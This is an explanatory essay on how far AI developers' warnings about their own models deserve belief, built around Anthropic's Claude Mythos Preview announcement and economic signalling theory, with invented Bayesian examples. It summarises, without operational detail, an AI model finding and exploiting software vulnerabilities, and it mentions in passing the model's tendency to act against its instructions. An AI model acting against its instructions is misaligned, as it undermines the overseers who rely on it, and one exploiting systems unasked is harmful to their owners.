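# Can AI developers' warnings about their own models be believed?

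## What a capability warning is and why its source is doubted

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes announce that one of their models can do something dangerous, and urge other people to prepare. A company may say that its model could help someone make a weapon, flood the internet with fake news or break into computers. It is hard to know how much to trust these warnings, because the company knows more about the model than anyone else but also gains customers, publicity and influence when people find the model impressive.

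On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, while everyone else had to rely on the announcement.

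Suppose the head of security at a regional hospital group reads it that week. She cannot try the model, and her budget for the year is already committed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), the technical post that Anthropic published the same day, advises people in her position to install security updates faster, automate much of their response to attacks and plan for old software that is no longer supported. All of that takes staff and money, and she has to decide whether to spend them on one company's word. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, said on 14 April that more than 250 heads of corporate security had reviewed an emergency briefing on the subject over a single weekend, but this is not yet evidence that they spent money in response.

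A *capability warning* is a developer's statement that a model can do something dangerous, issued so that others can prepare. It can be public or private. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports, for instance, that Anthropic briefed senior US officials about Mythos Preview before the launch. A *defender* is anyone who must act to limit the harm, such as a company's security team, a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software, a bank or a government agency. *Discounting* means giving a warning less weight than its words alone would justify, because of who issued it or how earlier warnings turned out. A hospital's head of security discounts a warning if she reads "we need to act now" but waits until next year because the sender sells AI.

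*Corroboration* is evidence for a warning from a party that does not gain if people believe it. Outside supporters may still stand to gain. Cisco's chief security officer strongly endorsed the April warning, but Cisco was a launch partner and sells security products. Alex Stamos, who once led security at Facebook and Yahoo, told Platformer that the project was "a big deal, and really necessary", but he now works for a security firm, which could find more customers if companies come to fear AI attacks. (Platformer's author, Casey Newton, told readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic and gave this as one reason for asking outside experts.) The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes much closer to meeting this definition. It ran its own trials of Mythos Preview and reported that the model can exploit systems with weak security. It has no product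 to sell, although an agency that exists to study AI risks has some stake in whether people believe warnings about them.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

The April warning concerned software security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. NIST, the US federal standards agency, defines the term more broadly in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, which also covers weak procedures and internal controls. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. An *exploit* is working code that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A *patch* is a correction to the software, and it protects only the machines where it is installed. Once a vulnerability is public, it usually receives a *CVE*, an identifying number in a public catalogue.

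In security, an *N-day* is a vulnerability that is already public but that many users have not yet patched. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that attackers do much of their real-world damage before users install the patch, a period called the "patch gap", and that the patch itself helps attackers by revealing where the flaw was. According to Carlini and colleagues, turning a published fix into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and Mythos Preview did it faster, more cheaply and without human help.

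Finding a vulnerability is different from exploiting it, so the number of vulnerabilities a model finds doesn't show how many ways it has to break in. A warning can be much stronger about one ability than the other. Carlini and colleagues describe an experiment with flaws that Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. But the same team said that one of the announcement's main examples, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, was not critical, and they thought it would be hard to exploit.

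Developers publish much of their evidence in a *system card*, a report on the tests they ran on a model and the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages and covers computer security, chemical and biological weapons, and the model's tendency to act against its instructions, among other subjects. It was the first card the company had published for a model it did not put on general sale. Anthropic stated in the card that its own safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. The card draws on work by outside testers, including government organisations, but the developer writes it and chooses what to include.

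### Three claims in one warning

A developer that issues a warning usually makes three claims. The *capability claim* is that the model can do something dangerous. The *misuse claim* is that people will use that ability to do harm. The *timing claim* is that this will happen soon or by a certain date. Anthropic made all three in its Glasswing announcement. It wrote that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (capability). It also wrote that this ability would spread, potentially to people with no commitment to using it safely, and that the consequences could be severe (misuse). It added that "it will not be long" before the ability spread (timing).

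Each claim can be true while the others are false. A developer may be right that its model can break into most systems, yet little harm will follow if the developer restricts access to it, if defenders patch the important flaws in time, or if criminals keep stealing passwords because that is easier. The engineering association IEEE explains that a vulnerability does no harm alone, because harm also requires an attacker who is able to exploit the flaw and a path to reach it.

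Conversely, a developer might exaggerate what its newest model can do while attackers do serious damage with older ones. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6, which anyone could already buy, had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they pointed it. So even if the hospital's head of security thought Anthropic had oversold Mythos Preview, she could not infer that her systems were safe.

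Warnings tend to be vaguest about timing. "Not long" gives no date, so a developer can defend it for years. Other people were more definite that April. Stamos told Platformer that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the maker's control, would catch up at finding bugs in something like six months, or by about October 2026. Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, expected "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected with AI agents within the year, according to an AFP report in The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*. Readers can later check both predictions, although "some sort of" makes Whitmore's less precise.

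The same evidence can also weaken one of the claims and strengthen another. In April, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, publicly available models. On its face, this makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional. It also suggests that some of the ability Anthropic expected to spread had already spread, which makes the warning more urgent for a hospital.

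A warning is *borne out* when the predicted capability, misuse or harm appears within the time the developer stated or implied. A warning can be borne out in only one of its parts, so two people who argue over whether "the warning came true" may well have different parts in mind. The same applies to a source's *track record*, meaning its past warnings compared with what later happened.

### Reasons for discounting

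Defenders who discount these warnings have three reasons. First, the developer gains from alarm. The Star's report noted that awe at Anthropic's technology helps its business and would make its shares more attractive if it went public, as it was then rumoured to be planning. Second, people remember GPT-2, the text-writing model that OpenAI withheld in 2019, as a *false alarm*, a warning not followed by the event it predicted. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that the industry "rolled its eyes". OpenAI had itself written in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was not sure the decision was right. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, notes that several people who signed the GPT-2 post later moved to Anthropic, and accuses them of repeating one routine ever since: "scare, hype, release". Third, sceptics say other warnings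 did not come true either. David Sacks, who led President Trump's council of technology advisers, charged Anthropic with "a history of scare tactics", though he said in the same statement that the world had no choice but to take this threat seriously.

These reasons for doubt do not apply equally to the three claims. Because a developer may benefit from alarm, readers should be cautious about everything it says. A past failure to foresee what criminals would do is a reason to doubt the developer's forecasts of misuse, but much less of a reason to doubt its report of what a model did in a test last month. Some experts seem to have made roughly this distinction. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that security specialists agreed the model's abilities mattered, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

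The obvious reply to the argument from self-interest is that a company loses sales when it withholds a model. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the commentator Rob Wiblin, who thought that Anthropic was giving up enormous revenue because of the risk. The post counters that the model may not have been ready for release, in which case Anthropic gave up little and gained publicity ahead of a share listing. It also questions where Wiblin's revenue estimate came from. The two sides disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by withholding the model, and an outsider could not tell from the announcement.

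A fourth difficulty would remain even if developers had no reputation for hype. Outsiders often cannot examine a withheld model, and the more dangerous a model is, the stronger the case for withholding it. Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were difficult to verify, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched and they could not responsibly describe them. As a partial remedy, they published hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints of secret documents that let anyone check later that the company has not altered the documents since.

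Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that human experts reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Schneier and Lie found this impressive but incomplete, because it leaves out how often the model flagged sound code, and a tool that does so constantly still needs skilled people to sort its output. Carlini and colleagues had a partial answer that covered memory errors but left the question open for other kinds of flaw. A standard tool can confirm memory errors automatically, and they had found no false reports in their work on FFmpeg.

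In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked how much better Mythos Preview really was than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had described in nearly identical terms, with "over 500" vulnerabilities instead of "thousands". The new model was private, so he too had little evidence beyond a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had already made a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, criticising the company for the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

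In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend's view that nobody can tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and he takes this as an argument for government oversight. The friend's view is fair for someone who has only the company's words, but a body that can test the model itself, as UK AISI did, is better placed to judge.

### What a mistake costs

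If the hospital group believes the warning and it is wrong, its staff will spend months on emergency updates while other security work waits. Some of those updates mean restarting machines that doctors are using. People who have rushed once for nothing may also be slower the next time, when the danger could be real. Volunteer maintainers already face a similar problem, since someone has to check every reported flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that they screened their reports before sending them to avoid overwhelming the recipients.

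Suppose the hospital group dismisses the warning and the warning is right. It then suffers what is in effect a *missed event*, a harm that comes before a warning or without one. The warning it ignored might as well not have been given. Anthropic thought that securing the world's software might take years, but expected AI abilities to advance substantially within months. If Stamos's six months were about right, a defender who waited for attacks as proof would start work after the attackers had their tools. Patients and others who had no part in the decision would also bear much of the loss.

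Deciding whether to act on a warning is rarely all or nothing. After its test, UK AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and network logging. A hospital should have these whether or not it trusts Anthropic, and they cost little extra if the warning turns out to be unfounded. Replacing an old records system two years early is a different kind of expense, and the head of security does need to decide how far to believe the company before taking it on.

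## Developers' incentives and when an interested party's warning deserves belief

A developer can gain or lose by warning people about its own model. Alarm can bring it attention, investors and customers, but can also reduce its sales and attract regulators and lawsuits. How far a defender should discount a warning depends on whether the developer has more to gain or lose by warning about that particular danger, and on whether it has backed the warning with anything hard to fake.

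### What a developer gains from alarm

Press attention is the easiest gain to document. Newport describes how Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, put aside the war with Iran to write about Mythos Preview, and called Anthropic's decision to withhold it a "terrifying warning sign". The Star relayed reports that the heads of America's biggest banks met the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary that same week to discuss what the model meant for security. Neither event was a sale, but banks buy a lot of software, so the attention of their heads is very valuable to a company that sells it.

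The evidence about investors is more circumstantial. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argued in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, that Anthropic was preparing the ground for a large share listing. She thought OpenAI, which had been warning about jobs, probably wanted to distract people from its management troubles and heavy spending. Both motives are plausible, but she inferred them largely from the timing, and a company that found a real danger in the months before a listing would have warned about it at the same time.

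A warning can also create demand for the developer's own remedy. Olson notes that AI companies have begun to attach solutions to their warnings. Anthropic offered Project Glasswing, and OpenAI published a 13-page document on 6 April with proposals including a public wealth fund, robot taxes and a four-day week. Security companies share this interest because they sell protection. Shlomo Kramer, who runs Cato Networks, and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike both told the press to expect a flood of new vulnerabilities.

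Finally, a developer's warnings may lead to rules that suit the company. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which Small explains as using safety warnings for marketing. But the phrase usually means that an industry steers its regulators until the rules serve the industry. To do that, a developer has to persuade lawmakers rather than buyers, and get them to write rules that its rivals will find harder to meet.

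Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made the usual form of this accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had used its Claude model. He told a US senator who had reacted with alarm that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him and hoped to regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had a stake too, because he was then still chief AI scientist at Meta, which had built its AI strategy on giving models away.

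### What a developer loses by it

A developer that wants to sell a model widely would rather have customers think it is safe. The dispute over how much revenue Anthropic gave up was about a model it had already decided to hold back. Developers have a stronger incentive to play down the dangers of a model that is already on sale, because an alarming discovery could force them to withdraw a product customers are paying for.

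A developer also cannot control how governments respond to its warnings. The April warning led Marcus to renew his call for an international agency and a treaty, whose rules would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. This weakens the charge of regulatory capture but does not refute it, since a large company may accept burdens that a small rival could not survive.

Warnings can also expose a developer to liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. If a developer writes that its model could break into hospital computer systems and someone later uses the model to do so, the hospital's lawyers can quote the warning to show that the developer knew of the risk. A cautious legal department would therefore prefer a vaguer warning or none at all.

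These incentives vary with the type of danger. A model that finds software flaws is probably also a good programmer, so warning about it also advertises the product. Other dangers make a product look defective or its developer look careless. Marcus mentions delusions and suicides in which ChatGPT has been implicated, and families have sued OpenAI over some of those deaths. Newport recalls that Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, a week before announcing Mythos Preview, and that security researchers promptly found serious vulnerabilities in the code. One would therefore expect developers to overstate dangers that come from a model's power and understate those that come from its faults or their own carelessness. A defender who watches only for exaggeration will be too trusting when a developer says its product is safe.

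### The marketing charge

Critics combine the first set of motives into one accusation, that developers advertise through fear. Olson makes this case at the greatest length. She cites GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019, and also draws on psychology. Studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers persuade better when they admit the weaknesses of their own case, especially before educated or sceptical audiences. She suggests that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, understood this early. In his twenties he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of his first company's main product, and he later told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong".

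If Olson is right, both honest and calculating companies would be frank, so a developer's frankness is not a reason to believe or disbelieve it.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* to describe criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. He was criticizing academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts about its product and add only that the consequences will be terrible. Friedman's column comes close to this, since it took Anthropic's account of the model as given and imagined every criminal and terrorist group using it. A developer that warns about its own model supplies both the boast and the criticism in the same document.

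Other critics doubted the evidence as well as the motive. Marcus thought that Mythos Preview was probably less dangerous than Anthropic had said, and recommended a thread by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, who had argued this. He also quoted a friend in the field who suspected the company of planting "seeds in the hype garden". The friend's main complaint, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's motive, was that the company had not made clear under what conditions the model found vulnerabilities or how much people had helped.

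Several of these critics, including Sacks, conceded a good deal to the other side. Marcus credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" for not releasing a potentially dangerous technology. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" of using cute cartoons to present products supposedly too dangerous to use. He compared it to the Manhattan Project announcing the atomic bomb in a Calvin and Hobbes strip. But he also acknowledged that hackers who use AI agents are a real threat.

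A motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false. A roofer earns money by telling people that their roofs leak, but some of those roofs do leak, so the sensible response is to look in the attic. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would also refute LeCun's objections and any security firm's reassurance that its customers already have all the protection they need.

Olson's column shows that a developer's motive doesn't settle whether its warning is true, because she applied the same suspicion to two warnings and reached different conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in January that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Olson compared this with figures available in April, including a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment over the previous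 three years. She found the warning hard to reconcile with that evidence, though figures for past years cannot refute a forecast about the next five. She wrote that it was difficult to judge how far the company was scaremongering about Mythos Preview without any insight into the model.

A motive also matters because it makes a developer more likely to warn about a harmless model, and listeners learn little from a warning they would have heard anyway. Newport therefore thought that readers should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it. Whether he is right depends on how much more often a developer warns about dangerous models than about harmless ones. Economists have studied for decades what makes those two rates differ.

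### Talk that costs nothing

*Cheap talk* is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk from a self-interested speaker can carry some information, as long as the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. The model is in equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

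In the standard numerical version of the model, an AI system's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and defenders want to match their effort to the danger. The developer wants their effort to be 0.1 higher than the danger justifies. This means the developer cannot report an exact figure and be believed. If defenders did believe such figures, the developer would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.4, and defenders would learn to subtract 0.1 from its reports.

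The two sides can do no better than two messages, "low" for dangers under 0.3 and "high" for everything above. Defenders respond to each message with effort equal to the average danger in its interval, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 0.3 wants an effort of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers prefer to say "high" when the danger is above 0.3 and "low" when it is below.

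"High" therefore covers 70% of the scale, and a defender who hears it cannot tell a danger of 0.35 from one of 0.95. If the developer wanted an effort 0.25 or more above what the danger justified, the defender could learn nothing from any message. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' interests move closer together, provided that both settle on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

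People seem to be somewhat more honest than in the model. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested it in the laboratory in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Senders' messages revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', but still more than the theory predicted.

In the model, a developer that wants somewhat more alarm than the facts support cannot make fine distinctions in severity believable with words alone, even if it means well. This would explain why phrases such as "severe consequences" are so common in capability warnings and so uninformative.

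### Whether withholding a model is a costly signal

A *costly signal* is an act that would not be worthwhile for a source whose claim was false. The idea comes from Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* how an employer can identify productive applicants before hiring them. In his example, less productive workers produce 1 unit and more productive workers produce 2. An education of length *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not study if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, and more productive workers will study if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though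 education in this example teaches them nothing useful.

Expense alone does not produce this result. Spence called it a "critical assumption" that the signal must cost more productive workers less. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. So even if Anthropic gave up a lot of money by withholding Mythos Preview, that supports its warning only if withholding would have cost more had the model been harmless.

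By Spence's argument, withholding a model makes a developer's warning credible only if a truthful developer loses less by it than a bluffer would. That may be the case, because a developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose trust. Withholding the model avoids those losses, whereas a developer that withholds a harmless model gives up sales and avoids no such harm. But a model that really can outdo most experts at finding software flaws would sell well, and a mediocre model would not, so the truthful developer loses more than the bluffer if only lost sales are counted.

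Some invented figures show how the two effects combine. Suppose a dangerous model would earn its developer 8 in general sales but expose it to 6 in expected damages, so that withholding it costs a net 2. An ordinary model would earn 4 and expose its developer to no damages, so withholding it costs 4. If being believed is worth 3, the developer of the dangerous model gains by withholding, while a developer bluffing about an ordinary model loses, so withholding is good evidence of danger. Now suppose selected partners would pay 2 for access to either model while it is withheld from general sale. Withholding then costs the truthful developer nothing and the bluffer only 2, which is less than the 3 gained by being believed. Both developers therefore withhold, and withholding is no longer evidence of danger.

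Under Project Glasswing, withholding meant a restricted launch in which partners could become paying customers. That reduced what Anthropic gave up, although Marcus notes that it also put some of its own money into the consortium. The result also depends heavily on the 6 in expected damages. If developers did not expect to bear any of the harm their models cause, withholding would cost the truthful developer 8 and the bluffer 4, and no outsider could take it as evidence of danger.

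Giving partners access also makes the developer's warning somewhat more believable than withholding the model from everyone would. Apple, Microsoft and the other partners have engineers who would notice if the model found nothing, so a developer with an empty claim would be unwise to let them use it. But this holds only if disappointed partners would say so, and a partner that values early access or sells security products has reasons to keep quiet.

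Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They distinguished signals by how the sender pays. A sender can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs at the start, for instance in testing facilities. It can pay in instalments over time, or pay up front in a way that its later conduct allows it to earn back. They gave Anthropic's earlier decision to delay its first Claude model, until a competitor had released something similar, as an example of restraint paid for in instalments. (Toner was at the time a director of OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT the report compared unfavourably with that delay.)

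By the same reasoning, withholding Mythos Preview becomes a stronger signal with every month of lost sales, but the signal is weaker if the wait makes customers more eager to buy and the company recovers the money later.

Even a perfect costly signal would show only that the developer believes its own warning, and a sincere developer can be wrong. Its staff may have misread a test or may know little about how criminals choose their methods. Withholding a model at great expense is reasonable evidence that the company's managers were worried, but much weaker evidence that the harm would occur when they predicted.

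### Facts that others can check

Anyone can later check whether some statements were true, which distinguishes them from both cheap talk and costly acts. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked how much a seller will reveal if it can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie. In his example, a seller offers a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says "there are at least six apples in the box", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore reveals how many there are, and no seller benefits from staying silent.

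A reader of warnings should therefore assume the least impressive facts that fit the words. The reader should take "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities to mean a few thousand, and should assume the model's false-alarm rate was high if the developer leaves it out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of evidence and may conceal any of them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism" about whatever is missing, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

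Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a limited number of facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a 245-page system card. The salesman then reports the most favourable facts, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. Suppose a developer ran 40 tests and describes the five most striking results. Readers can't assume that those five are typical, but the selection is not a sign of fraud, since an honest company with limited space would choose the same way. They can reasonably infer that the other 35 results were no more striking than the least striking of the five.

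Newport's advice to discount nearly everything resembles one equilibrium in Milgrom's model, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing useful. Milgrom set this equilibrium aside as unreasonable because a buyer would not in fact ignore very precise and relevant information. If defenders refused to listen to any developer, developers, like the salesman, would have no reason to publish details that the defenders could check.

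Three of the models' conditions often fail for AI warnings. The first is that the interested party cannot make false statements. Grossman's seller does not lie because it guarantees its claims and has to pay if they prove false, while a developer may face no comparable penalty for an exaggerated announcement. Anthropic's published hash commitments partly address this problem, but a defender has to decide how to respond before anyone can check them.

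The reader must also know that the seller has the information. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken study sellers whose tests occasionally give no clear result. A seller with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one whose tests were inconclusive, so some information always stays hidden. Outsiders usually don't know which tests a developer ran, so if an announcement contains no figure for attacks on well-defended networks, they can't tell whether the developer tried and failed or didn't try.

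Warnings raise a further difficulty that ordinary sales claims don't. Grossman's buyers know that the apple seller wants them to think the box is full, but a developer may want people to find its model frightening in one document and safe in another, often about the same model. The rule "assume the worst about whatever is missing" then leads to opposite conclusions. The reader should suppose that the omitted results were less alarming than the published ones if an announcement is meant to alarm, but more worrying if the document accompanies a product launch and is meant to reassure. A defender has to work out what the developer wanted from each document before inferring anything from what it omits.

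Most real warnings mix checkable and uncheckable claims. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to a sender who can use both free messages and messages that are costly to falsify. As the cost of falsifying shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches that of cheap talk alone. A press release with two checkable findings and a page of uncheckable description deserves belief mainly for the findings, and only to the extent that the developer would be caught if they were false.

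### Reputation and its limits

Spence said his theory was for people who, like job seekers, enter a market rarely and so have little chance to build a reputation for reliability. AI developers are few and issue warnings repeatedly, so reputation should give them some of the credibility that job applicants get from costly signals. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a source with unknown motives. The source becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Even a selfish source therefore has a reason to be honest for a while, because its credibility will be worth something later.

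In the same model, a source is most tempted to sacrifice its reputation for a profitable lie when that one lie brings a large reward and the source has little to lose afterwards. Being believed is worth unusually much to a company when it lists its shares, so the critics' point about timing is stronger than a general complaint about hype. But a listed company also has to deal with investors, customers and regulators for years, and would lose a good deal if they found out that it had misled them.

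The public may not find out that a source has lied. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's work to sources whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. When an honest guru is sometimes wrong, the public cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie, and an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". AI developers are in this position whenever they forecast misuse. If the predicted attacks do not come, the developer can answer that defenders patched in time or that criminals chose an easier method, and sometimes the answer will be true. A developer has far fewer excuses if it makes a false claim about what a model did in a test.

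Benabou and Laroque concluded that trading by insiders may need to be restricted where others cannot easily verify the truth. Such restrictions target the reward for misleading people, so they do not rely on detecting lies. Applied to AI, this approach would focus less on whether a developer is sincere and more on what its managers and investors can sell while the alarm lasts.

### A worked example

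The figures in this example are invented. Before hearing any warning, the head of security at the hospital group thinks that 10% of new models of a certain kind are dangerous to systems like hers. She expects the developer to warn in 90% of cases where its model is dangerous. She also expects it to warn in 30% of cases where the model is harmless, because alarm is profitable and tests can mislead.

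Suppose 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous. The developer warns about 90 of them and 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Of its 360 warnings, 90 are right, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%.

The *likelihood ratio* gives the same answer more quickly. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 90% divided by 30%, or 3. The odds of danger were 1 to 9 before the warning. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. The warning presented the danger as a fact, so an estimate of 25% discounts it heavily, but that is still more than double her original 10%.

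Now suppose an independent laboratory runs a test that is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8. Of the 90 dangerous models that came with a warning, 72 test positive, and so do 27 of the 270 harmless ones. After a warning and a positive test, the probability of danger is 72 out of 99, or about 73%. After a warning and a negative test, it is 18 out of 261, or about 7%, which is lower than before the warning.

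Whether she should act depends on the *cost-loss threshold*, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its price. One calculates it by dividing the cost of the precaution by the loss that it prevents. Suppose that a successful attack would cost the hospital group $10 million. Faster updates and better monitoring would prevent that loss and cost $1.5 million, so their threshold is 0.15. Replacing the old records system early would also prevent it and would cost $4 million, which gives a threshold of 0.40. (For simplicity, the example assumes that a dangerous model leads to an attack unless she takes one of these precautions.)

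At 25%, the warning alone justifies the updates, but she should wait for the independent test before deciding whether to replace the records system. Newport's rule would be right only for the expensive precaution. If the test came back negative, she should keep the current system and stop paying for the extra updates.

A developer that always warned would warn about all 100 dangerous models and all 900 harmless ones. The warning's likelihood ratio would be 1, so the probability that a model is dangerous would stay at 10%, however sincere or eloquent the warning was. A warning is informative only because the developer sometimes has nothing alarming to report and keeps quiet.

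Motives to understate danger have the reverse effect, making warnings more credible and silence less reassuring. Suppose that fear of lawsuits and lost sales made a developer warn about only 50% of its dangerous models and 5% of its harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 10, and a warning would raise the probability of danger to about 53%, enough to justify even the new records system. This is why people tend to believe admissions that hurt the speaker, and why a warning about a model already on sale deserves more weight than the same warning about a model the developer never planned to sell. If this reluctant developer says nothing, the chance of danger is 50 in 905, or between 5% and 6%, compared with 10 in 640, or under 2%, when the first developer says nothing.

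The 73% figure assumes that the laboratory's mistakes are independent of the developer's. Suppose instead that the laboratory borrows the developer's setup, and that a flaw in it, such as target computers with their usual protections switched off, caused 90 of the 270 warnings about harmless models. The laboratory will repeat all 90 mistakes and get false positives for 10% of the other 180 harmless models, or 18 more. In total, 108 of the 270 harmless models (40%) will test positive, and the test's likelihood ratio will fall from 8 to 2. The probability of danger after a positive result will then be 72 out of 180, or 40%, which is exactly the point at which replacing the records system breaks even.

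Sceptics can make the same mistake with evidence against a warning. Newport listed several findings that small, cheap models could match results Anthropic had advertised, including one from the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face and one from the researcher Stanislav Fort. A reader commented below the article that the chief executive was only quoting Fort's experiment. Schneier, whom Newport also cited, had relied on the same experiment, which was Aisle's work. Readers who took these as three separate results would have counted one experiment three times.

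### What five past warnings can tell

The hospital's head of security assumed how often the developer warns about harmless models. A real defender would have to estimate this from the developer's track record, and such records are short. If someone had scored five of a developer's past warnings and none was borne out, that would be too little evidence to conclude that its warnings are worthless.

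Five misses in a row are weak evidence against a source. A source whose warnings came true 45% of the time would miss five times in a row in about one case out of twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Warnings can also be useful when they come true much less often than that. In the example, the developer's warnings were right only 25% of the time, which was enough to justify the cheaper precaution.

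The informative developer has a 0.75⁵, or 24%, chance of five straight misses. The developer that always warns, and is right 10% of the time, has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance. The record is therefore about 2.5 times more probable if the warnings are uninformative. If the head of security had thought either kind of developer equally likely to be behind the warning on her desk, she would have given it a 17.5% chance of being right, halfway between 10% and 25%. After learning of the five misses, she should think it 29% likely that she is dealing with the informative kind, which lowers the warning's chance of being right to about 14%. Her estimate falls by only three percentage points, but that takes it just below the threshold of 0.15.

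Scoring a single warning differently can also reverse the conclusion. If one of the five warnings was borne out, the informative developer would have a 40% chance of producing that record (5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴) and the uninformative one a 33% chance (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴), so the record would be slight evidence that the developer is informative. A warning can be right about a capability but wrong about misuse or timing, so two fair-minded people could easily disagree about one score in five and reach opposite views of the developer.

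Each further miss multiplies the odds against the developer by 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. It would take 17 misses in a row to make the record twenty times more probable for a developer whose warnings meant nothing than for one whose warnings were informative. This assumes that the warnings were independent. If several concerned successive versions of the same model and rested on the same mistaken idea about how criminals work, their misses would be little more evidence than a single miss.

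## Experiments and field studies on false alarms and interested sources

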